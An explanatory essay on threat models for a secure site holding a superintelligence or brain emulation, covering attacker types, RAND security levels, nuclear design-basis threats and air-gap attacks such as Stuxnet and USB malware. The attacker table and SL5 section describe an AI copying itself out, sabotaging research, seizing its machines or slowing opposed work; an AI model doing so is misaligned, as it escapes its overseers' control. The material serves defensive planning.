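# Threat models for a secure site holding a whole-brain emulation or a superintelligence

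## What would such a site hold, and what would count as losing it?

A whole-brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as that brain would. A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built either. A government that had one would presumably keep it on a guarded site. No such site exists, so the people protecting it would have to work out how others might attack it using evidence from AI data centres now under construction, nuclear facilities, hardened military bases and recorded attacks.

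Security planners use a threat model to state what they are protecting, from whom, against which attacks, and what they leave out. They must first identify what they are protecting, because guards who don't know whether it is a secret, a machine or a person can't know which failures matter.

### Superintelligence and model weights

Today's AI models are stored as files containing billions of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust during training until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model. A superintelligence might work differently, but many people who expect one soon think it will come from training the same kind of model on more data and more processors.

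In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) define superintelligence as AI significantly more capable than humans at all tasks, which is slightly stricter than the definition above. Their report is advocacy for a secure, government-backed American project to build it. For timing, they rely on Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that superintelligence may well arrive before the end of the decade, and on interviews with employees of the leading laboratories. The interviews are good evidence of what those employees believe, but weaker evidence of what will happen.

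As of October 2026, there is no general agreement that any AI is superintelligent, and no accepted test for it. A site would therefore probably hold a succession of increasingly capable models, and nobody could say exactly when one of them became superintelligent. Harris and Harris conclude that planners can't wait for that threshold before they start, because secure buildings and trustworthy hardware take years to procure. This conclusion holds even if their dates are quite uncertain.

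### Whole-brain emulation

"Emulation" means something narrower than imitating a person. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in their 2008 roadmap for the field. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means available. An emulation matches them by running the same internal causes, at some chosen level of biological detail. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It may catch the writer's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model will most likely invent one. A true emulation would find the memory, or report that it had none. (A spy who wants to learn what a person knows would therefore get far more from the emulation.)

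Making a whole-brain emulation requires recording the activity of a living brain, mapping its wiring, and writing software that reproduces both. The mapping destroys the brain, because technicians fix it chemically, cut it into slices often tens of nanometres thick, and photograph each slice under a microscope.

When Zanichelli and colleagues published in October 2025, researchers had complete wiring maps for the roundworm *C. elegans* and the fruit fly, and were still checking one for the zebrafish larva. The largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The human equivalent was also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and people had fully checked 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Nobody had recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons individually and at the same time. The cost of mapping a neuron had fallen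 from an estimated $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain of 10¹¹ neurons would cost about $10 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

Emulating a human brain will take more than money and microscopes. Large computer clusters have already run simulations approaching the human brain in size, but with simplified neurons, and researchers have not settled which biological details a faithful emulation needs. By the survey's estimate, fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on the problem. Even if progress since the survey has been fast, a human emulation would still be far off, much later than the dates Aschenbrenner and others give for superintelligence.

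A state might want an emulation in the hope of multiplying trusted human thinking during the critical period in which others are developing superintelligence. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, examines this hope. On the evidence above, emulations would have to arrive much sooner than anyone has reason to expect.

### The site

The plausible site for a frontier model is a very large data centre, with halls of processors, storage for the weights and their backups, a city-scale power supply and cooling equipment. Engineers, researchers and guards would work there.

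An emulation might need less. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simple neuron models takes 1 to 2 terabytes of memory, and the largest processor they mention has 288 gigabytes. A mouse has about a thousandth as many synapses as a human, so a human emulation at the same level of detail might fill the memory of 3,500 to 7,000 such processors. They would fit in a hall or two, which a government could put almost anywhere. But the estimate depends heavily on the level of detail. In the 2008 roadmap, the processing requirement rises ten-thousandfold, from 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations per second, between a model of spiking neurons and one that also follows the electrical state along each neuron's branches.

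In the nearest existing case, the US Department of Energy, which runs the country's nuclear weapons complex, chose four of its properties in July 2025 for private AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, the Paducah uranium plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. The energy secretary called the effort "the next Manhattan Project" in the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development* (2025).

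Paducah is the furthest along of the four sites with published plans. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes a 1.8-gigawatt campus with 2 gigawatts of new gas generation, up to 2.6 gigawatts of batteries, over $100 billion of private money and about 600 permanent jobs. The department expects construction to finish in 2031, while the partners' joint statement, in Rigzone's *DOE, Private Partners Launch $100B Data Center Project in Kentucky*, gives 2032. At 750,000 homes per gigawatt, a rule of thumb, the campus could draw as much power as 1.35 million homes. The joint statement puts computing capacity at just over 1.2 gigawatts, which leaves up to a third of the supply for cooling, losses and reserve. According to WTOP's *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data* (2026),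 about 30% of the money will be spent on buildings and power, and the rest on servers, routers and chips. By value, then, most of what an attacker could destroy there is equipment that the owners could replace, if chip makers had enough supply.

Savannah River has a closer tie to the weapons complex. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center and Energy Project* (2026) reports that Amentum will negotiate a lease for a 1-gigawatt data centre with about 2 gigawatts of its own generation, at first from gas and later from nuclear power. The selection is not a final award, and the security evaluations are still to come.

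These projects resemble the imagined site in their land, power supply and government landlord, but in little else. At Paducah the government owns the land, the investment firm Brookfield will operate the data centre, NextEra Energy will own the power plant, and local utilities will sell the electricity. In July 2026 Brookfield was still in talks with commercial partners about who would use the space. A planner for a site holding a national secret would have to decide which of these parties supplies the guards, which staff need security clearances, and who is responsible for a failure at the boundary between two owners.

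Harris and Harris doubt that ordinary commercial construction can reach the standard. They want a new building with security designed in from the start. That security would cover the origin of the hardware and software, the energy supply, staff vetting, control of the AI itself, and side channels (unintended leaks of information through radio emissions, power use, sound, heat or timing).

### Theft, tampering and destruction

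Information security distinguishes between confidentiality (protection against theft), integrity (protection against tampering), and availability (protection against destruction or outage). A trained model and an emulation are both data on a computer, so an attacker could threaten either in all three ways, but the losses would be different.

Someone who steals a model takes a copy and leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice the theft and has no way to get the copy back. Laboratory insiders told Harris and Harris that state-backed thieves were regularly taking the weights of leading models. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it, because the insiders are anonymous and the public cases Harris and Harris cite mostly concern other things, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets.

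A stolen emulation is also a stolen file, but it might be a person. It would contain that person's memories, including any secrets. A captor could question or threaten it, then restore it to an earlier state, so that it remembered none of this, and start again. The captor could also run a hundred copies at once. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) lists illicit copying among the violations that an emulation might suffer without being able to detect them.

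An emulation's size gives its defender one advantage, because larger files take longer to copy. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish their weight counts, so the first row of the table assumes a trillion weights at two bytes each. The emulation rows use order-of-magnitude guesses from the 2008 roadmap, and the last row comes from Zanichelli and colleagues. The copying times are calculated for a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

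| Data | Terabytes | Time to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, a trillion weights | 2 | 27 minutes |
| Human emulation: spiking neurons and their connections | 8,000 | 74 days |
| Human emulation: electrical state of every neuron's branches | 10,000 | 93 days |
| Human emulation: chemical metabolites as well | 1,000,000 | 25 years |
| Human emulation: proteins as well | 10,000,000 | 250 years |
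| Raw scan of a human brain | 2 to 2.8 billion | over 50,000 years |

The 8,000 terabytes are 10¹⁵ connections at eight bytes each, four for where the connection leads and four for its current state. Scaling up the 2025 mouse estimate gives 1,000 to 2,000 terabytes, which is reasonably close to the older figure. An alarm on unusual outgoing traffic would have weeks to catch the theft of an emulation, but less than half an hour to catch the theft of the model. Faster links and better compression would shorten both times. Someone could avoid the alarm altogether by carrying out hardware, which would be easier with the model because its two terabytes fit in a pocket, while the emulation would fill 400 large drives.

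Tampering is harder to detect in an emulation than in a finished AI model. A finished model's weights normally stay fixed during use, so its keepers can store a short digital fingerprint of the file somewhere safe and check the file against it later. An attacker who wants to add a hidden behaviour does better to act during training, while the weights are still changing. An emulation's state keeps changing with experience, so a fingerprint taken on Monday won't match on Tuesday even if nobody has tampered with the emulation. A planted memory or a weakened loyalty might look like an ordinary change of mind. Keepers could perhaps log every input and rerun the emulation to check that it ends up in the same state, but that means running a second copy of the person.

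An attacker might also erase every copy of a model. The developers could train another, because they would still have, or could reassemble, the training data, the code and their own knowledge. The new model wouldn't be the same file, but it should do the same work. Retraining would take processor time, and the delay may hurt the developers more than the electricity bill. National-security professionals described to Harris and Harris a scenario in which China copies an American laboratory's nearly finished work, then deniably sabotages the original while Chinese companies complete the stolen version. In that case, a delay of a few months could decide who finishes first.

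A lost emulation may be impossible to recreate, because the scan consumed the brain. The scan data could in principle serve as a backup, but at 2 zettabytes or more they are some 250,000 times the size of the simplest emulation, and a site might well have discarded them. Even if it kept them, they would lack everything the emulation had experienced since the scan. Destroying the only copy might therefore kill a person. Some philosophers hold that consciousness depends on the specific hardware of the brain, and on their view the attacker would have destroyed an extraordinary scientific object but killed nobody. A planner can't settle that question and doesn't need to. A serious chance that the emulation is a person is reason enough to rank its loss above that of a model, and to keep more than one copy even though each copy is another thing to steal.

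### Does the danger depend on computer security?

Security protects the emulation itself, and Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) argue in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* that it also affects how dangerous emulation would be for everyone else. They tie the risk closely to the balance between attackers and defenders in computer security. Emulation looks comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights over processor time, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if processor time is easy to steal. This makes sense because emulations need processors to run, so where anyone can seize processors, the most successful thief can run the largest population of emulated workers, analysts or soldiers.

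Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness depends on the same condition. Publishing the technology should make it safer if the people running emulations can keep their computers secure, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is "deep and unavoidable". They point to some arguments that the computers can be kept secure, and so tentatively favour open scientific methods and free software.

That conclusion is careful, but its premise still has to be argued. A published method lets many parties build their own emulations, which works against monopoly. But a thief who has the method also knows how to run a stolen emulation, and that matters little only as long as theft is hard. If Harris and Harris are even half right about how easily spies get into today's laboratories, it is safer to plan for theft being easy, at least until somebody demonstrates better security.

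*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues against openness on different grounds. Researchers can't produce whole emulations without first producing partial ones, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. Securing the computers at the finished site wouldn't prevent this, because the harm comes from what researchers learn and share while working toward a whole emulation.

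Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it safer for emulation to come early, while processors were slow and its effects would be gradual. That argument is weaker now, because processors have sped up while scanning has lagged. Whenever the first human emulation comes, there will probably be plenty of hardware to copy it onto.

### Protecting an emulation from its keepers

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) gives a reason to count the organisation running the site as a possible attacker, alongside the outsiders and disloyal insiders in most threat models. Chomanski starts from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis's definition, under which one party is vulnerable to another if it needs something to flourish that only the other can provide and is free to withhold. An emulation fits this definition almost perfectly, because it needs processors, power and an unaltered memory, and whoever runs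 the machine can withhold any of them. Chomanski notes that small children are in a similar position but grow out of it, whereas an emulation with an adult's mind might stay in it for its whole existence without ever having agreed to it.

Chomanski argues that whether it is permissible to create such a being depends on how others can be expected to use their power over it. Creating one would be fine if people were reliably just, and plainly wrong if they were sadists. Real people fall in between, so he looks at the institutions that already protect the vulnerable, including child-protection services, research ethics boards and animal-welfare law, and finds little evidence that they do it well. Sandberg had proposed that emulated people should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, and that encryption and tamper-resistant machines might help. Chomanski replies that the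 people enforcing those protections would be the same sort of people the emulation needs protecting from.

He prefers competition. Emulations that could earn money could hire protection agencies or choose their citizenship, and leave when a protector failed them. Each additional independent provider would make them less vulnerable to any single one. The scheme has obvious gaps, and he admits, for example, that an emulated dog can't sign a contract. A secure government site poses a harder problem, because to leave, an emulation must send a complete copy of itself across the perimeter. The guards couldn't distinguish this from theft, and if the emulation knows state secrets, they would be right to stop it.

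## Who would attack it, and how do planners decide which attacks to prepare for?

Planners can start by listing possible attackers and asking what each would want, because they can infer a good deal about which attacks to expect from an attacker's motives. A thief and a departing emulation, for example, might look the same to the guards but have different motives.

The most obvious attackers are rival states and criminals, but planners also need to consider extremists, insiders (people or systems with authorised access that cause harm, willingly or not), the government that hosts the site, and the AI itself. Any of them might try to steal a copy, tamper with the system, seize it, delay the work or destroy it. The table shows what each would gain. Its entries are judgements about motive, because nobody has attacked such a site.

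| Attacker | Steal | Tamper | Seize | Delay | Destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival state | A copy to run at home | A hidden loyalty, or spoiled research | Little, short of war | Time to catch up | A last resort if it is losing |
| Criminals | Something to sell | Payment from a client | Free processor time | Pressure to pay a ransom | Little |
| Extremists | Secrets to publish | A public failure | Publicity from an occupation | A halt to construction | An end to the project |
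| Insiders | Money, or a job elsewhere | Revenge, or a foreign state's pay | Little, if alone | Relief of a grievance, or of fear of the AI | The same, more drastically |
| Host government | Copies for agencies outside the agreed controls | A system that obeys one faction | Control over a private owner | A pause | Keeping it from an invader |
| The AI or emulation | A copy of itself outside | Successors that share its goals | Control of its own machines | Less work on tasks it opposes | Little, except against a rival system |

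### What the aim rules out

Theft requires an intact file, a working route out and, usually, secrecy, so a state halfway through stealing a model has good reason to avoid explosions, power cuts and anything else that brings in investigators. Someone who wants to steal the processors has a similar reason to avoid damaging the building. An attacker who only wants destruction has an easier job because he doesn't have to log in, understand the software or carry anything away.

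This restraint can end suddenly, as in the scenario Harris and Harris report of Chinese theft followed by sabotage. Once the thief has a complete copy, the original is useful only to the victim. A site that discovers a successful theft should therefore expect a higher risk of sabotage.

Some attackers would rather destroy an emulation than steal it, because they want to silence the person. For example, if the emulated person could identify a state's spies, that state might gain more from erasing every copy than from stealing one.

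A real attacker can also fall into more than one row. In October 2026 the US Justice Department announced that an OpenAI engineer had been arrested and charged with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, a member of the Saudi royal family kept in touch with him and tried to hire him for a new AI company in Saudi Arabia. The charge is unproven, and no public evidence shows that a government directed him. But a planner who listed such a person only under "insiders", and not also under "rival state", could badly underestimate the help available to him. AI companies seem to take the threat from states seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, describes them recruiting from the intelligence agencies.

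The host government is a hard attacker to plan for because it may own the land and pay the guards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American policy research organisation RAND warns that some countries' intelligence services have a history of operating against targets on their own soil. AI companies in those countries will find their models much harder to protect than the report's main analysis implies.

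The AI itself could be an attacker if it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its developers did not intend. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) classify a model that sabotages research or copies itself out of the site as a distinct kind of insider. Their draft has no measures specific to such a model yet, but they expect many of the defences against state attackers to work on it too.

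### Violence against AI firms in 2026

Planners assessing the threat from extremists can now draw on an actual attack as well as reasoning about motive. Early on 10 April 2026, according to prosecutors, a 20-year-old man from Texas threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and set a gate on fire. According to the Associated Press account in Newsmax's *Man Charged in Attack on Sam Altman's Home* (2026), less than an hour later he was at OpenAI's headquarters, three miles away, threatening to burn it down. Gold (2026), in *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home held without bail*, adds that he allegedly tried to break the doors with a chair. Police arrested him outside and say he was carrying more incendiary material and a manifesto calling for the killing of AI executives and their investors. Nobody was hurt.

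Prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard. He pleaded not guilty, and his lawyer said he had been in an acute mental health crisis and called the case "a property crime, at best". In July a judge set a date for the preliminary hearing, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). Officials said the suspect's writings warned of "impending extinction" from AI. The Future of Life Institute and PauseAI, which campaign about that danger, condemned the violence.

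Two days after the firebombing, someone in a passing car fired a round near Altman's house. Broadband Breakfast's *Opposition Toward OpenAI Brings Two Violent Attacks on CEO’s Home* (2026) counts this as a second attack, but police booked the two suspects for negligent discharge of a firearm, and that charge is weak evidence that they were targeting Altman. The week before, someone in Indianapolis fired about 13 shots at the home of a councilman who had supported a new data centre. The motive there was clearer because the shooter left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS".

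Police records describe several lesser incidents. On 15 April a man got into Anthropic's lobby by following an employee who had swiped a badge. He told a guard that an executive was "going to be killed" and that he had come to warn someone. In June a man in Oklahoma, angry about a refund, threatened to bring a pistol to the company's office. The Wall Street Journal's *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* reports both incidents. It also reports that online threats against AI chiefs and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May, then fell slightly in June. That count comes from Liferaft, which sells threat monitoring, and it measures online posts, which are a poor guide to how many people will act.

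Data centres have also drawn crowds. On 6 November protesters broke into a building site for a Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam, and some climbed a crane (*Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, The Korea Times, 2026). Some clashed with police, who detained between 150 and 200 people on suspicion of trespassing (*Protesters Climb Crane, Set Off Flares At Microsoft Data Centre Site*, NDTV, 2026). The protesters said they wanted to stop construction. In the table's terms they were seizing and delaying, and it would be a mistake to group most of them with someone who throws firebombs.

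These people went to homes, lobbies and a construction site, where there are fewer guards, and none of them got near a running server hall. A planner who defends only the finished building would not have been prepared for any of them.

### RAND's scales of attackers and protection

Attackers as different as a lone arsonist and a foreign intelligence service are easier to compare on a common scale. RAND built one for AI in 2024. It has five grades of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, based on how much skill, time and money an attacker can put into one operation. Each of RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, describes protection meant to stop an attacker of the same-numbered grade. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the attacker definitions in full.

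| Attacker grade | Comparable operation | Budget | What the matching security level should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | SL1: likely thwart them |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | SL2: likely thwart most of them |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with fewer resources but real access | $1 million | SL3: likely thwart them |
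| OC4: standard operations by leading state institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, with state resources | $10 million | SL4: likely thwart most of them |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, working for years | $1 billion | SL5: "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of them |

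The wording in the last column rightly gets more cautious toward the bottom. The budgets are also easy to misread. At OC4, $10 million split among 100 people is $100,000 each for the year, which would barely cover their salaries. The figure makes sense only as spending on top of the hacking tools, listening posts and network of agents the state already has.

To build the scales, RAND interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists, staff of AI companies and two specialists in insider threats. The team then listed 38 attack vectors (ways of getting at the weights) in nine categories, ranging from guessing passwords to bribery, armed break-in and military takeover. A vector went on the list if the team found a real case of it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts reported cases that were not public.

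The experts next helped to rate how feasible each vector was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). If a vector scored above 1 for a grade, RAND included defence against it in the matching security level. Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for every grade up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5. A company that prepares only for criminals could reasonably ignore all eight, but would then be open to a state that used any of them.

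The scores are rough estimates of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection, where success means bringing the attacker meaningfully closer to the weights. They are not success rates against a hardened site. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and the leading states can each mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year. If ten of those were aimed at one site, and each independently had a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%.

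RAND's experts agreed fairly well about weak attackers and much less about strong ones. Some thought SL3 protection would stop anybody, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Planners can use an average of these views as a benchmark, but averaging doesn't settle who is right.

RAND's report covers only the theft, copying or mimicry of weights. It lists armed break-in as a way of reaching the files, but leaves out a missile strike that destroys them. A site could therefore meet every SL5 requirement and have no defence against someone who wants to destroy it. The scale also misplaces the attackers of April 2026. An OC1 attacker could easily afford a Molotov cocktail, yet RAND's scheme doesn't include active protection of executives until SL5. That may be sensible if the worry is a state coercing an executive to obtain the weights, but a firebomber can act without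 a state's support.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later applied the same scales to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that improve AI systems, and found 44 attack vectors. An insight may be short enough to pass on in conversation, so a site could lose one even if it guarded its weights perfectly. The experts they consulted were most concerned about human intelligence gathering (bribery, seduction, coaxing people to talk). They also rated some attacks, such as those using exposed passwords, as feasible even for amateurs.

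Thiergart and colleagues work for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that draws on AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. They plan for RAND's OC5 attacker, which has about 1,000 experts, years to work and up to $1 billion. But they want to protect integrity and availability as well as confidentiality, and they expect states to want either to acquire an advanced AI or to stop a rival from having one. Their main example is a laboratory close to automating its own research, which is about as close to the imagined site as any published standard comes. RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. The task force wants companies to be able to achieve it by 2028 or 2029, and its March 2026 draft concentrates on what they must start building years ahead.

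### The strongest attack an operator must defeat

Nuclear regulators choose attacks differently, by setting a design basis threat, which is the strongest attack that a site's operator must be able to defeat. For American power reactors, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission publishes a general description of this threat. The attackers are well trained and willing to die. They may attack in several groups through different entrances, using automatic weapons, explosives and a vehicle bomb, with help from an insider and a cyber-attack. The Commission gives operators the secret details, such as the attackers' numbers and equipment, which the operators use to train and test their guards.

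This means the operator doesn't have to guess whether an attack will come. It only has to show that its guards and barriers would defeat this particular force. It isn't responsible for stopping a stronger one, and possibly no one is.

Under a US federal rule, 10 CFR 50.13, a company applying for a reactor licence need not design against attack by "an enemy of the United States". The rule dates from 1967, when an opponent of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida argued that the plant should be able to withstand an attack from Cuba. The reasoning was that the armed forces are responsible for defending the country, and that a private company couldn't realistically build a plant to withstand war.

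The Commission drew a similar line when it revised the design basis threat in 2007. After the attacks of September 2001, campaigners wanted it to include a deliberate crash by a large airliner, but the Commission declined. It left stopping the aircraft to other federal agencies, including the military, while operators had to prepare to limit the damage from fires and explosions. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 2009.

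This division of labour is reasonable, but cost can influence it. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined an earlier revision and found that the Commission's staff had removed some proposed changes after hearing from the industry. To the auditors, this made it look as if the threat depended on what companies thought they could afford to resist.

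If the owner of a private AI data centre claimed the same exemption, it would remove most of the threat model, because enemy states have the strongest reasons to attack. A government link makes the exemption harder to justify. A state that owns the site can divide the work among its agencies, but it is still responsible for defending against foreign attacks. The US Department of Energy already sets a design basis threat for its nuclear weapons sites, separate from the Commission's rules for power plants.

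The state can also provide things that no company has, such as classified warnings, control of the airspace and proper background checks. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether private vetting of staff can ever be good enough for SL5 without government help. But rivals learn from a visible government link that the work matters, and in wartime the link may make the site a more obvious military target.

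On a campus with public land and private tenants, the operator's plan can rely on the military to handle aircraft only if the military has agreed to do so and has assigned people and equipment that could arrive in time.

### Multiplying the probabilities

A common formula is meant to tell planners how much protection is worth buying:

risk = chance of attack × chance that the defence fails × consequence

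It works well for ordinary crime. Suppose a site expects two attempted break-ins a year, one in ten succeeds, and each success costs $1 million. The expected loss is 2 × 0.1 × $1 million, or $200,000 a year. (The first term is a rate here, because there may be more than one attempt.) A better fence that halves the success rate saves $100,000 a year, so it is worth buying if it costs less than that per year.

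Suppose the defence at a superintelligence site would fail against half of armed attacks, and that a failure would cause a loss of $100 billion, about the private money planned for the Paducah campus. One adviser puts the chance of an armed attack at 1 in 100 a year, and another at 1 in 100,000. The expected loss is $500 million a year on the first estimate and $500,000 on the second. A defence costing $50 million a year might be well worth the money or a waste of it, and no record of past attacks can show which adviser is right.

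Waiting for data wouldn't help much. If ten comparable sites ran for ten years without an attack, statisticians could say with 95% confidence only that the annual chance of an attack was below about 3% per site, which is three times the first adviser's figure. That estimate also assumes a constant chance, but a rival's reasons to attack would grow as the AI improved.

Unlike storms, attackers respond to defences. Strengthening the front gate may make an attack there less likely and an attack through a supplier more likely. The first two terms of the formula therefore depend on each other, and a planner who estimates them separately will get the wrong answer.

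The consequence may be just as hard to estimate. Planners have no accepted monetary value for the death of an emulated person, or for a hostile government gaining the only superintelligence. If they enter an enormous number, even a tiny chance of attack will justify almost any expense. If they leave the loss out because they can't price it, the formula will justify spending only on things with a known price, such as furniture and equipment.

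The formula is still useful for comparing two defences against the same attack. If neither defence changes the chance of attack or the consequence, those terms are the same on both sides and cancel. Planners then need to know only which defence fails less often, and they can often test that with exercises.

### Starting from the losses

Planners can avoid some of this guesswork by starting with the site's goals and the losses they want to prevent. *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers* (Comer and Young, 2026) calls this approach "Goals and Losses First", in contrast to "Threat First" security, and applies it to an AI data centre facing a hostile state. The paper uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis, which the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed to prevent accidents.

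The analysts first list the losses the owner will not accept. They work out which conditions could lead to each loss, and which people or machines control those conditions. They then identify actions that would create those conditions if taken, omitted or badly timed, and write constraints to prevent this. They consider attackers late in the process, as one of several possible causes of a bad action.

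Suppose the unacceptable loss is a copy of the weights leaving the site. One dangerous condition is a machine that holds readable weights and has an outside connection, so the constraint is that no such machine may exist. This constraint applies equally whether the attacker is a foreign hacker, a bribed engineer or the AI itself, so planners don't have to estimate which of them is most likely to try.

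Comer and Young removed every step and feature that the work didn't need, and the resulting site looks more like a factory than an ordinary data centre. It has special-purpose equipment, fixed software, no networking, tightly restricted deliveries and very few people, and it tolerates interruptions. They think adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside". They also report that their method helped executives agree on a strategy in two days instead of two months. This is encouraging, but it is the presenters' own account of their project, and nobody has yet tested such a site against one designed by listing threats.

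Planners who use the method still need to think about attackers. "Nobody may break through the wall" is a sound constraint, but an engineer has to know whether to expect a crowbar or a truck bomb. A design basis threat supplies that information, so the two approaches work quite well together.

The choice of which losses to prevent also affects which designs are acceptable. A site that tolerates interruptions gives little leverage to an attacker who can only cause a short outage. But if the owner is racing a rival and counts a lost month as unacceptable, the same tolerance becomes a weakness. For an emulation, a sealed building with no network and hardly any people might amount to solitary confinement. If the analysts count harm to the emulated person as a loss, they would have to reject that design even if nobody attacked the site.

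## How could a cyber-attack reach computers cut off from the internet?

A site like this would probably keep its most important computers behind an air gap, with no network connecting them to the outside world. This stops the most common kind of hacking, in which someone in another country sends commands over the internet. But the computers still need new software, training data, spare parts and repairs, and an attacker can try to use any of these to reach them.

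### Stuxnet

The best-known case is Stuxnet, malicious software (malware) that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium-enrichment plant in Natanz. The plant's control computers weren't on the internet. Investigators traced the earliest known infections to a few Iranian companies, several of which worked on industrial control systems, so a contractor may have unknowingly carried the malware in on a USB drive or a laptop. Most analysts attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, though neither government has officially admitted it.

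Inside the plant, Stuxnet searched for the Siemens controllers that ran the centrifuges. It changed the centrifuges' speed until some of them broke, while showing the operators recordings of normal readings. Outside analysts estimate that Iran had to replace about a thousand centrifuges. Security researchers discovered the malware in 2010.

By RAND's count, Stuxnet used at least four zero-days, which are flaws that a software maker doesn't yet know about and so hasn't fixed. Windows computers also trusted parts of Stuxnet because those parts carried valid digital signatures, made with keys stolen from two hardware companies.

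Stuxnet's makers couldn't rely on sending it new instructions once it had crossed the air gap, so they needed detailed knowledge of the plant's systems in advance. A planner should therefore also keep the drawings and parts lists for a site's cooling and power equipment secret.

Iran went on enriching uranium after Stuxnet. In *The End of the Gray Zone?*, Bahrami, Chang and colleagues (2026) use Stuxnet as an example of how cyber-attacks often have temporary effects that the victim can reverse. They also point out that it didn't need to break any particular centrifuge on any particular day. Someone who wants to delay a rival's AI project by a few months could be just as flexible about targets and timing.

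An air gap protects better against theft than against sabotage, because a thief has to get several terabytes out after getting in. Someone who wants to corrupt training data, alter code or turn off the cooling only has to get in, as with Stuxnet.

### USB drives

In 2021 the Slovak security company ESET published a study of 17 malware frameworks that attackers had built over 15 years to cross air gaps. All 17 used USB drives and attacked Windows computers, according to SecurityWeek. According to RAND's summary of the study, states were suspected of building all of them, and many ran for years before anybody noticed. Almost half exploited a software flaw to start automatically when someone plugged in the drive. Almost half could also bring commands in and carry responses back, but only as fast as someone carried the drive between computers.

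The absence of Linux cases in 2021 may partly reflect where investigators looked, since ESET's security software runs largely on Windows machines. Most AI clusters run Linux, and the absence is weak evidence that a Linux site would be safe.

The attacks have continued since the count. ESET's *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems in Europe* (2024) describes a group that used one set of air-gap tools against a South Asian embassy in Belarus in 2019 and a different set against a government organisation in Europe from May 2022 until March 2024. ESET thought it quite unusual for one group to deploy two such toolsets in five years.

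A site can make this route much harder by disabling USB ports and bringing files in through a single station where staff inspect them. It also has to keep the isolated machines up to date. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas warns that an air gap doesn't protect "outdated systems or poor employee habits". But staff must carry every update across the gap, so the site has to choose between crossing more often and waiting longer for repairs.

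### Suppliers and repairs

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a product before the buyer receives it. The policy institute IAPS consulted 21 security experts for its report *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which lists cables, cooling systems and power systems among the things an attacker might alter before installation. A guard at the gate is unlikely to find a hidden change in sealed equipment that the site ordered.

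Attackers can also tamper with software before it reaches the site. RAND describes how attackers replaced one component of a test version of PyTorch, a library that many AI developers use, with a malicious package that extracted sensitive data from the machines that installed it. The package couldn't have sent that data out of an isolated network, but one written to spoil a training run could still work there because it wouldn't need to send anything.

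An attacker could also break an important service on purpose, expecting engineers to plug in an outside device to find the fault. RAND's highest protection level therefore forbids such connections even during a critical failure. This rule will sometimes keep the site down longer. The site's managers have to accept that before an emergency, because during one they will be under great pressure to make an exception.

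Connections also appear by accident. Many secret American networks automatically test whether they can reach the internet, and one expert told RAND that unintended communication happened about 300 times a year. This was a remark in an interview rather than a published measurement, and it isn't clear whether the expert meant each network or all of them together. Even if the true number is much lower, staff have to keep checking that an air gap still exists.

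### Side channels

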